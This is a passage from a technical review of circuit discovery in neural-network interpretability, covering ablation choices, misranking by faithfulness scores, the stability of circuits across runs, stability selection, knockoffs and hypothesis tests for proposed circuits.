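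A small example shows how the faithfulness score can mislead a search. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and let t be 1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Component K outputs k, a feature of the prompt that is also 1 or −1 but is unrelated to the answer. Component P outputs kt. Component A multiplies the outputs of K and P, which gives k · kt = t. Component B adds 0.2t, so the model's output is 1.2t. Mean ablation replaces the outputs of K and P with their averages, which are both 0.

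| Components kept | Output | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| K, P and A | t | 0.04 |
| P and A | 0 | 1.44 |
| B and any one other | 0.2t | 1 |

If the circuit is limited to two components, the one with the best faithfulness score includes B, even though A supplies five sixths of the model's output, because A multiplies by zero when K is left out. Resampling instead of zeroing gives the same ranking, because a value of k from another prompt has the wrong sign half the time, and A then contributes −t.

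A similar problem in statistics is misspecification, or fitting a model of the wrong form. Suppose that y = x₁², where x₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that x₂ = x₁² + e, where e is independent noise with variance 2. Only x₁ determines y. But x₁ is uncorrelated with x₁², so even with unlimited data, a linear regression gives x₁ a coefficient of zero and selects x₂, which explains half of the variance in y.

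*The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models* (2010) therefore defines a different target for such cases, a sparse approximation to the best linear approximation of the true function. That best linear approximation may itself involve many variables. A circuit search is in a similar position because it chooses among small circuits that run alongside ablated signals, and usually none of them reproduces the model exactly. The best-scoring circuit is the best approximation under those conditions, but it may not consist of the components that matter most in the intact model.

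A model of the wrong form can still support correct conclusions. *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models* (2019) points out that if the variables are related to one another in a suitable way, the standard test of a variable's coefficient is still valid in large samples as a test of whether y depends on that variable once the others are known. In the example, if x₂ were a linear function of x₁ plus independent noise, the coefficient of x₂ would correctly be zero.

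*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the corresponding hope for a circuit, that its kept components treat replacement values much as they treat real ones. Suppose that two coordinates of a layer's activations always lie within a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both possible, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and which no prompt produces. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. Hadad and colleagues need essentially the same closure condition for their patching guarantees.

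Leaving the natural region is sometimes harmless. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. They add that the same departure can be harmless for one claim about the network and harmful for another.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested how often faithfulness misranks circuits when no search is involved. They took circuits that earlier researchers found by hand for four language-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters). They made variants of each circuit by replacing some of its components or edges with ones outside it, keeping its size the same. The replacements ranged from a single component or edge to 75% of the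 circuit.

They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by its KL divergence from the full model, using resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn. On 100 other prompts, always using resampling, they measured held-out agreement, the share of the circuit's answers that matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, they instead counted any later year as correct. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness has the worse held-out result. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits and, in brackets, the average number of percentage points lost on the held-out prompts by choosing the wrong circuit.

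| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness under zero ablation did not predict held-out performance on Greater-Than. On ten InterpBench models, which have planted circuits, faithfulness under resampling misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs.

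Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four search methods. They ran each method 30 times per task and fixed the circuits' size in advance. Edge-SP is Subnetwork Probing with a gate on each edge. These results pool the four language-model tasks, and each comparison is between circuits from the same method.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
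| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The misranking rate changed little with the measure of faithfulness. Under resampling, the pooled rate was 18.0% for the KL divergence, 16.4% for a logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities.

Most of the mistakes under resampling were small. Among the search outputs, the median loss was 0.67 points, and the loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. Those 36 pairs are 0.7% of all the pairs compared. The share was the same for the edited circuits (333 of 50,535 pairs), but under zero ablation it was 21%.

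### What the misranking rates measure

Some of the small reversals may be noise. Each circuit ran on 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement values, for 300 runs in total, so a loss of 0.67 points usually means two answers. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse such a difference.

Others may arise because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The first circuit has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but picks the other answer. The second picks the model's answer but has a divergence of about 1.57, because it is far too confident. The second circuit therefore scores better on held-out agreement, even though the first is closer to what the model does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree, and argue that what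 matters is how much behaviour is lost in practice.

The results for mean and zero ablation are harder to interpret because the held-out test always uses resampling. The rate of 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling rank Greater-Than circuits very differently, but not which ranking is right. There are reasons to prefer resampling, but if the held-out test used zero ablation instead, resampling might appear to misrank circuits. The rates under resampling are therefore stronger evidence against faithfulness, even though they are lower.

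Held-out agreement also measures behaviour, not mechanism, as Geng and colleagues say. It does fall when they damage a reference circuit. On IOI, it averaged 99% after one swap, 66% after they replaced a fifth of the edges and 48% after they replaced three quarters. But a circuit that reaches the same answers by another route would also score well. On Docstring, the hand-found circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time and circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37%. These scores are little evidence of which circuit is closer to the model's computation.

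### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search outputs. Each pair had a held-out loss of at least 0.5 points, and the KL divergence misranked it on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some ablated signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random groups of signals per pair, restoring between 80% and 5% of the places where a component received ablated input. If a restoration corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, they tested it on the held-out ones.

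Restoring signals outside both circuits reversed 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. Restoration at the 5% level was enough in 60 cases and typically involved 17 connections. So a ranking can depend on a few signals outside both circuits, even when the replacement values come from real prompts.

The figure of 96 is less decisive than it looks, because a search with up to 50 attempts can easily succeed by chance. If each attempt were independent and had a 5% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. Most restorations that worked on the validation prompts also worked on the held-out ones, so the reversals are not just noise in the prompts. But Geng and colleagues did not run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoring signals reversed those rankings equally often, the experiment would show that rankings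 are easy to reverse, not that restoring the context corrects them. The paper also acknowledges that the restored signals may carry information about the answer that the circuit could not compute by itself.

### How much the score depends on the test

The large differences between ablations fit what Miller and colleagues found two years earlier. They listed six choices that define a faithfulness test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to remove signals from a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

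For the hand-found IOI circuit, resampling gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only positions outside the circuit. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the IOI circuit a substantially lower score than dividing first would have. On some prompts, the circuit's score was tens of thousands of percent.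 The average therefore hides large errors in both directions, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

They conclude that researchers should choose the ablation to fit the question. Zero ablation suits those who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name is due, and mean ablation suits those who take that decision as given. In a forum discussion, one reader objected that averaging over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name is due about as well as zero ablation does. This was conceded in the reply, so "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless the researcher also names the prompts used for the average.

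This explains why two reasonable tests can disagree, but not every disagreement is a matter of choice. Geng and colleagues found misranking even when both measurements used resampling. Their work also doesn't show which ablation method is safer to prefer. Mean ablation misranked more pairs of edited circuits than zero ablation on IOI, but far fewer on Greater-Than.

### Choosing the best replacement value

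Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to reduce the distortion by choosing better replacement values. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs, and only this kind of harm shows that a component matters. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

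Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output when the component's value is a, and L measures their disagreement. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by each constant it might draw, so it cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

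Li and Janson compared ablation methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table gives the disagreement under optimal ablation as a share of the disagreement under each alternative. The circuits in the last column are the best their search found for each ablation.

| Alternative | Single component (median) | Circuit with 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11% | – |
| Mean ablation | 33% | 38% |
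| Value from a random prompt of the same task | 18% | 12% |
| Value from the same sentence with other names | 89% | 68% |

They argue that most of the damage from applying zero ablation, mean ablation or random resampling to a single component comes from spoofing. Replacements from a matched prompt come closest to optimal ablation, but some tasks don't have a suitable match for every prompt. A matched prompt can also leave useful information in place, because it shares most of its words with the original.

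Optimal ablation also makes the hand-found circuits look better. For IOI, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less disagreement than the hand-found one under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, smaller circuits beat the hand-found one by about 85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method because careful manual work probably identified the important components. Their argument is plausible but somewhat circular, since the hand-found circuits are also hypotheses.

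A constant cannot restore information that varies between prompts. In the example with K, P and A, the best constant for K is 0, which mean ablation also uses, so a two-component search would still choose B. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but A fails in this example because of deletion.

Well-chosen constants may also raise the wrong circuit's score. Li and Janson acknowledge that such constants could bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small and the low-overlap IOI circuits weaken that argument.

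Optimal ablation is also difficult to combine with some searches. The best constants depend on what else the researcher has ablated, so an algorithm like ACDC would have to recompute them for every candidate, though gate searches can learn the constants and the gates together. Mueller and colleagues later used a version in their benchmark that needs less compute. Before the search, they learn one vector for each component, starting from the component's mean, and then keep it fixed. They learn each vector with only that component ablated, so it may not be optimal when the search ablates most of the network at once. Geng and colleagues did not include optimal ablation, so its misranking rate is unknown.

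### When a kept component changes its role

A more direct check is to compare what a component does in the circuit with what it does in the intact model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) does this for a pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which trains models whose weights are mostly zero. The method looks for a small circuit that performs a task well, but doesn't require the circuit to match the full model's outputs.

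One circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name uses a single attention head. In the original model, that head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit it attends equally to every token, but it still works because the kept parts of its value signal are strong only on names. In another circuit, a unit that responds positively to male names in the original model responds negatively to female names after pruning. A researcher who looked only at the pruned network would misdescribe how the head and the unit behave in the original model.

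The method could even find circuits for a task that the model had no reason to learn. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit with over 95% accuracy that used about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

Testing on new prompts sometimes exposed the problem. In a simplified version of IOI, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite the second person's. Many of the 77 successful runs produced circuits that failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it could not have been relying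 on that shortcut.

Drori adopted zero ablation because it usually produced smaller circuits than mean ablation, but the post later suggests that mean ablation might have been more faithful. One reader proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded components instead of all of them, so that a search could no longer rely on one set of removals whose effects happen to cancel. The adversary would need limits, such as using the same ablation for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break good circuits by exploiting noise.

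### What to report with a circuit

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the report states all six of the choices Miller and colleagues describe, the prompts that supplied the replacement values, and the output measure. The output measure should match the claim. A logit difference between two names can support a claim about the model's choice between those names, but a claim about the model's whole prediction needs something like the KL divergence. If the score is a ratio, the report should state whether the researcher averaged before or after dividing.

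Researchers should then repeat the test on the same circuit with at least one other ablation. An edge that matters under zero ablation but not under resampling probably carries something that is the same in every prompt, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr example. Using several output measures with one ablation is not a substitute, because the measures can all favor the wrong circuit. In Geng and colleagues' comparisons of search outputs on the four language-model tasks, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of cases.

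When two circuits have similar scores, researchers should report the difference in their scores on new prompts, with its uncertainty, and keep both circuits if the prompts can't distinguish them. For any component whose role they describe, they should also compare its activations in the circuit and in the intact model, because none of these scores would show that the role had changed.

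## Stable results and control of false inclusions

The same search can return different circuits when run on slightly different prompts. Repeating it many times shows which edges depend on the choice of prompts or settings, and statisticians have used this idea to build procedures that limit the expected number of false selections. But these limits rest on assumptions that a network's edges may not meet, and an irrelevant edge can appear in every run.

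### How much circuits change between runs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation for EAP, EAP-IG and related methods. Some of it comes from the model itself. When the researchers ablated each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

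A search averages these scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages, so edges near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change. The researchers repeated the search on newly generated datasets, on rephrased prompts and on 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original set of prompts and drawn from it with replacement. The table averages over GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama 3.2 and up to three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

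| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not directly comparable because the last one leaves out subject–verb agreement, on which the circuits in one Llama model had errors of around 75%. Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows probably reflects another difference between the experiments.

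Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and ablation, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on Greater-Than, where circuits of 10 and 28 edges share three edges of a possible 10, and 0.071 on IOI, where circuits of 9 and 6 edges share one. The circuits have only 3 to 33 edges, so a few edges can change the overlap a lot. The Greater-Than result is more informative because both circuits gave the model's answer on about 80% of prompts. On IOI, both failed to do so on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap mainly shows that two poor circuits can differ.

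The paper suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8, a tentative threshold. It also notes that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of the variation could disappear with more prompts or better estimates.

### Noise, templates and a better score

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) divides variance in circuit discovery into three kinds. Resampling variance comes from drawing new prompts from the same source, and rephrasing variance comes from rewording the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness differs from prompt to prompt.

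To reduce resampling variance, they propose a new way of scoring edges, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like the version of EAP-IG that moves the model's input, it goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let aₖ be the signal on an edge after k steps and gₖ the gradient of the output with respect to that signal. For a signal that is a single number, the two scores are

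EAP-IG: ((a_K − a₀)/K) · Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, even if the signal changes much more in some steps than in others. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the signal changes in that step.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's score, in the limit of many small steps, has a property they call additive order preservation. If the output is a sum of separate branches, the score ranks the branches by how much ablating each one changes the output. This holds because adding up a branch's gradient along the path its signal takes gives the exact change in output from ablating that branch. EAP-IG lacks this property. Suppose x moves from 0 to 1 and the output is x + 1.2y², where y = x². Ablating the first branch changes the output by 1, and ablating the second changes it by 1.2. CEAP's scores match these values, but EAP-IG gives 1 and 0.8, so it ranks the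 branches in the wrong order.

The theorem covers branches that simply add up, but most edges in a transformer feed into later nonlinear components. It also concerns the order of the scores, not their variability, so experiments are needed to test whether CEAP gives more stable circuits. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did or about as much, and they were about as faithful. The gain depends on the model, the template and the number of edges.

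Wu and colleagues found that different templates use different circuits, so more data or better scores would not remove the variance from rephrasing. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. The average over a mixed set of prompts therefore depends on the mix of templates. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers the countless ways to word a task. Their results can be reconciled with the overlap of 0.799 for rephrased prompts in the earlier experiments if most of those rephrasings stayed within one group of templates.

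They consider the variance across samples mostly harmless. Even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, the error in the faithfulness ratio sometimes reached 20, where 0 is perfect. The largest errors usually occurred on prompts where the model's change in output, the denominator of the ratio, was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

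### False selections early on the lasso path

An L1 penalty can select irrelevant variables even without noise and when the variables are independent. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables. Two hundred of the variables had a coefficient of 4, the rest had no effect, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. These effects are so strong that the 200 largest coefficients from ordinary least squares almost certainly belong to the 200 relevant variables.

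The lasso did much worse. As λ decreased, it selected an average of only 32 relevant variables before the first irrelevant one. When it had found all 200, an average of 15% of its selections were irrelevant. In each of 100 simulations, at least 22 irrelevant variables entered before the last relevant one.

Su and colleagues prove that false selections are unavoidable when the relevant variables make up a fixed share of all variables and the sample grows in proportion to the total number of variables. The minimum share of false selections depends on the share of relevant variables the analyst wants to find, and no choice of λ gets below it, even one made after seeing the data. The lasso's shrinkage causes these false selections and also explains Wainwright's sample-size threshold.

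This result shows what happens with fewer observations than Wainwright's guarantee of exact recovery requires, so the two are consistent. For 200 relevant variables out of 1,000, the guarantee would need about 2,700 observations. A circuit search could easily have too few, since the hand-found IOI circuit contains about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, a small but not negligible share. The result applies to a lasso on random ablations, for example, but not to a penalty on the number of variables, which causes no shrinkage.

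### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose a way to limit false selections that works with almost any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run the method on that half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the runs.

Stability selection was tested on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples. To create variables known to be irrelevant, the values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples. The lasso, with λ chosen for the best predictions, included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six unshuffled genes.

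Let p be the number of candidates, q the average number selected per run and V the number of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps. If π is above ½, the expected value of V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

The proof needs two assumptions. The original method must do no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant variables must be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. Together these imply that each irrelevant variable has a probability of at most q/p of selection in one run. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

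- Split the data into two separate halves. The probability that the method selects a given irrelevant variable in both is at most (q/p)².
- If the method selects a variable in a fraction π of all halves, it must select it in both halves of at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the splits.
- The probability that a fraction with an average of at most (q/p)² reaches 2π − 1 is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

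For a search over p = 32,500 edges that selects q = 500 per run, with π = 0.9, the bound is 250,000/(0.8 · 32,500), or about 9.6 false edges. To lower the bound to one false edge, the search could select only about 160 edges per run. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough that the method could select every relevant variable. For a circuit the size of the IOI circuit, which has 1,041 edges, this raises the bound to about 42. The bound does not limit how many relevant edges the procedure misses.

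Exchangeability is the harder assumption to defend. An edge from a head that represents the model's answer is more likely to be selected than an edge from a head that ignores the names, even if the model uses neither for the task. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well on two real sets of variables that probably violated the assumption, but those were gene and DNA data with simulated outcomes.

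*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption by bounding a different quantity: the number of kept variables that the original method rarely selects, whether or not they are relevant. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) points out that this version does not need the assumption about random guessing either. But the bounds do not limit how many irrelevant variables are kept if the method selects them often.

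### A stable mistake

In the three-variable regression example with coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso selects the irrelevant x₃ in every large sample, so x₃ passes any cutoff π. Repeating the search measures how much the result depends on the sample, so it does not expose an error that recurs in every large sample.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann give a similar example with 200 variables. The first two are relevant. The third is irrelevant but has a correlation above 0.5 with both, so the lasso always includes it. If λ is set so that the lasso usually selects just these three, then q is about 3 and the bound with π = 0.9 is 0.06 false selections, but the actual number is 1. The bound fails because the third variable is not exchangeable with the other 197 irrelevant ones.

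Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy, the randomised lasso, changes the penalties as well as the data. In each run, every variable independently gets either the normal penalty or a larger one. Suppose the larger penalty in the three-variable example is three times the normal one and both are equally likely. With enough data, the lasso excludes x₃ if its penalty exceeds two thirds of the sum of the other two. This happens in 37.5% of runs, when x₃ gets the larger penalty and at least one of x₁ and x₂ gets the normal one. The lasso therefore selects x₃ in only 62.5% of runs but x₁ and x₂ in nearly all, so a cutoff of 0.9 gives the right answer. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the method can recover the support even when the irrepresentable condition fails, as long as no small group of variables is too close to being redundant. But their proof requires an effect size that grows with the number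 of relevant variables to the power 3/2.

Redundancy causes false exclusions. If either of two components is enough and each run keeps one of them at random, each has a selection frequency of about 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.9 drops both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that a researcher can also measure how often a method selects at least one member of a group. That frequency would be 100% here, but the researcher would have to know which components belong together.

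### Stability methods for circuits

Several researchers have adapted these ideas to circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) computes each edge's score on several bootstrap samples and keeps the edge if a confidence interval for its average score lies entirely beyond a threshold. The interval is μ ± zσ/√m, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score across m bootstrap samples and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. However, σ already measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Dividing it by √m makes the interval shrink as m grows, even though resampling adds no new prompts. With 100 bootstrap samples, the interval is ten times too narrow to reflect that uncertainty.

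*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning thresholds instead of the data. The method starts from a graph of how a model's features affect one another on a single prompt, prunes it under several combinations of thresholds, and treats the edges that survive every time as the core. In one analysis with three combinations, 2.5% of the edges belonged to the core and 73% survived under fewer than half of the combinations. Parekh states that the method gives no formal error control because the researcher chooses the thresholds and they are not exchangeable.

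All the pruned graphs in *CIRCUS* also come from the same scores, so an error in an edge's score is present in every graph. In an analysis with 25 combinations, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times as much influence, on average, as edges that survived only one, so much of their stability comes from having large scores. Parekh found some causal evidence for the core. Transplanting the activations of the core's features from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer. The shift was 57% as large as the shift from transplanting the activations of every feature that survived any pruning, compared with 20% for the same number of random features.

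*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that does not need exchangeability but covers only stability. The method deletes each prompt with probability d, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component if, with 99.9% confidence, the component's selection probability is above a threshold θ. The guarantee holds for any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where r is log(1.5 − θ)/log d, rounded down. The paper's settings for image models, d = 0.6 and θ = 0.95, give r = 1.

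The formula holds because the random deletions remove all r edited prompts with probability dʳ, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most 1 − dʳ. If θ minus this amount is at least ½, most runs still select the component.

Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the component stays certified after the edits, but this does not follow. Suppose there are six prompts and the search selects a component whenever at least one remains. With d = 0.6, its selection probability is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%. If the researcher removes one prompt, the probability falls to 92.2%, so the component loses its certificate even though most runs still select it.

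The procedure still produced smaller circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search, it reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone. On Greater-Than it needed 1% instead of 4%. Anani and colleagues conclude that the circuits provably reflect the concept and not artefacts of the dataset, but their theorem does not establish this. If every prompt contains the same shortcut, the search can select the edges for that shortcut in every run, and the procedure can then certify them.

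### Knockoffs

The knockoff method estimates the number of false selections by giving each variable a decoy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies it to SAE features. Valid knockoffs must meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all variables and knockoffs unchanged.
- The knockoffs contain no information about the outcome beyond what the original variables contain.

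The analyst then runs a lasso on the variables and knockoffs together. For variable j, let Wⱼ be the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. If the variable adds no information about the outcome, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with W ≤ −t therefore indicates how many irrelevant variables have W ≥ t. The analyst keeps the variables with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

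(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is at most a chosen level, such as 0.1. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected, to that level.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film reviews, using each review's positive or negative label as the outcome. At a level of 0.1, the method selected 129 features with a W of at least 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

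The guarantee requires that swapping features with their knockoffs leave the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and nearly the same covariances as the features. But SAE features are typically zero on most inputs, and one of the selected features was active on only 5% of the reviews. Normally distributed knockoffs almost never equal zero, so they violate this condition. The outcome was also a human label rather than Pythia's output, so a selected feature may carry information about a review's sentiment that Pythia never uses.

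Knockoffs are even harder to construct for a circuit that spans several layers. If the other recorded activations completely determine the activation of component j, the same relationship must hold after swapping j with its knockoff. The knockoff then has to equal the original on every prompt, so the lasso has no basis for selecting one over the other. This is normal in a network, because the outputs of earlier components determine those of later ones.

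A researcher can avoid the problem by using a random on/off mask to ablate each component independently. A second random mask with the same probabilities, never applied to the network, is a valid knockoff of the first because it meets both conditions exactly. A false selection would then be a selected component whose ablation has no effect on the output, whichever other components are missing. However, few components may have exactly zero effect, so controlling false selections in this sense would not necessarily produce a small circuit.

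### Testing a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test circuits that others have already proposed. Their three strictest tests each start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts. With their tolerance of 0.1, the true share must lie between 40% and 60%.
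- **Independence:** if the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. As a reference, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from each. The test assumes that each edge's effect is larger than at least 90% of these reference effects. An edge fails only if there is strong evidence against this, after a correction for testing many edges.

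The tests were applied to six circuits, with resampling as the ablation. Induction is the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
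| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the compiled circuits pass all three tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, fail all three and include unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

In a more lenient test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of edges from outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the effect of removing it, especially when the ablation uses resampling.

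The equivalence test considers which of the two scores is higher but not by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly worse than the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. Passing is also weak evidence if there are few prompts. A circuit that outperforms the model on 70% of all possible prompts should fail, but a standard test at the 5% level with 20 prompts would pass it about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real departures from the ideal.

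## Changing the components or the model to make recovery easier

To make recovery easier, a researcher can have the search select from learned features instead of heads and neurons, or train the model in a way that can produce smaller circuits. Both approaches use sparsity, so each raises the question of whether its sparse solution is the right one.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. Researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to avoid this problem. Leaving out a constant term, an SAE approximates a layer's activation vector x by

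x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its strength on that token. The directions make up the dictionary, and the list of strengths is the token's code. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation. To keep the code sparse, it either adds an L1 penalty on the strengths or allows only the k largest to be non-zero.

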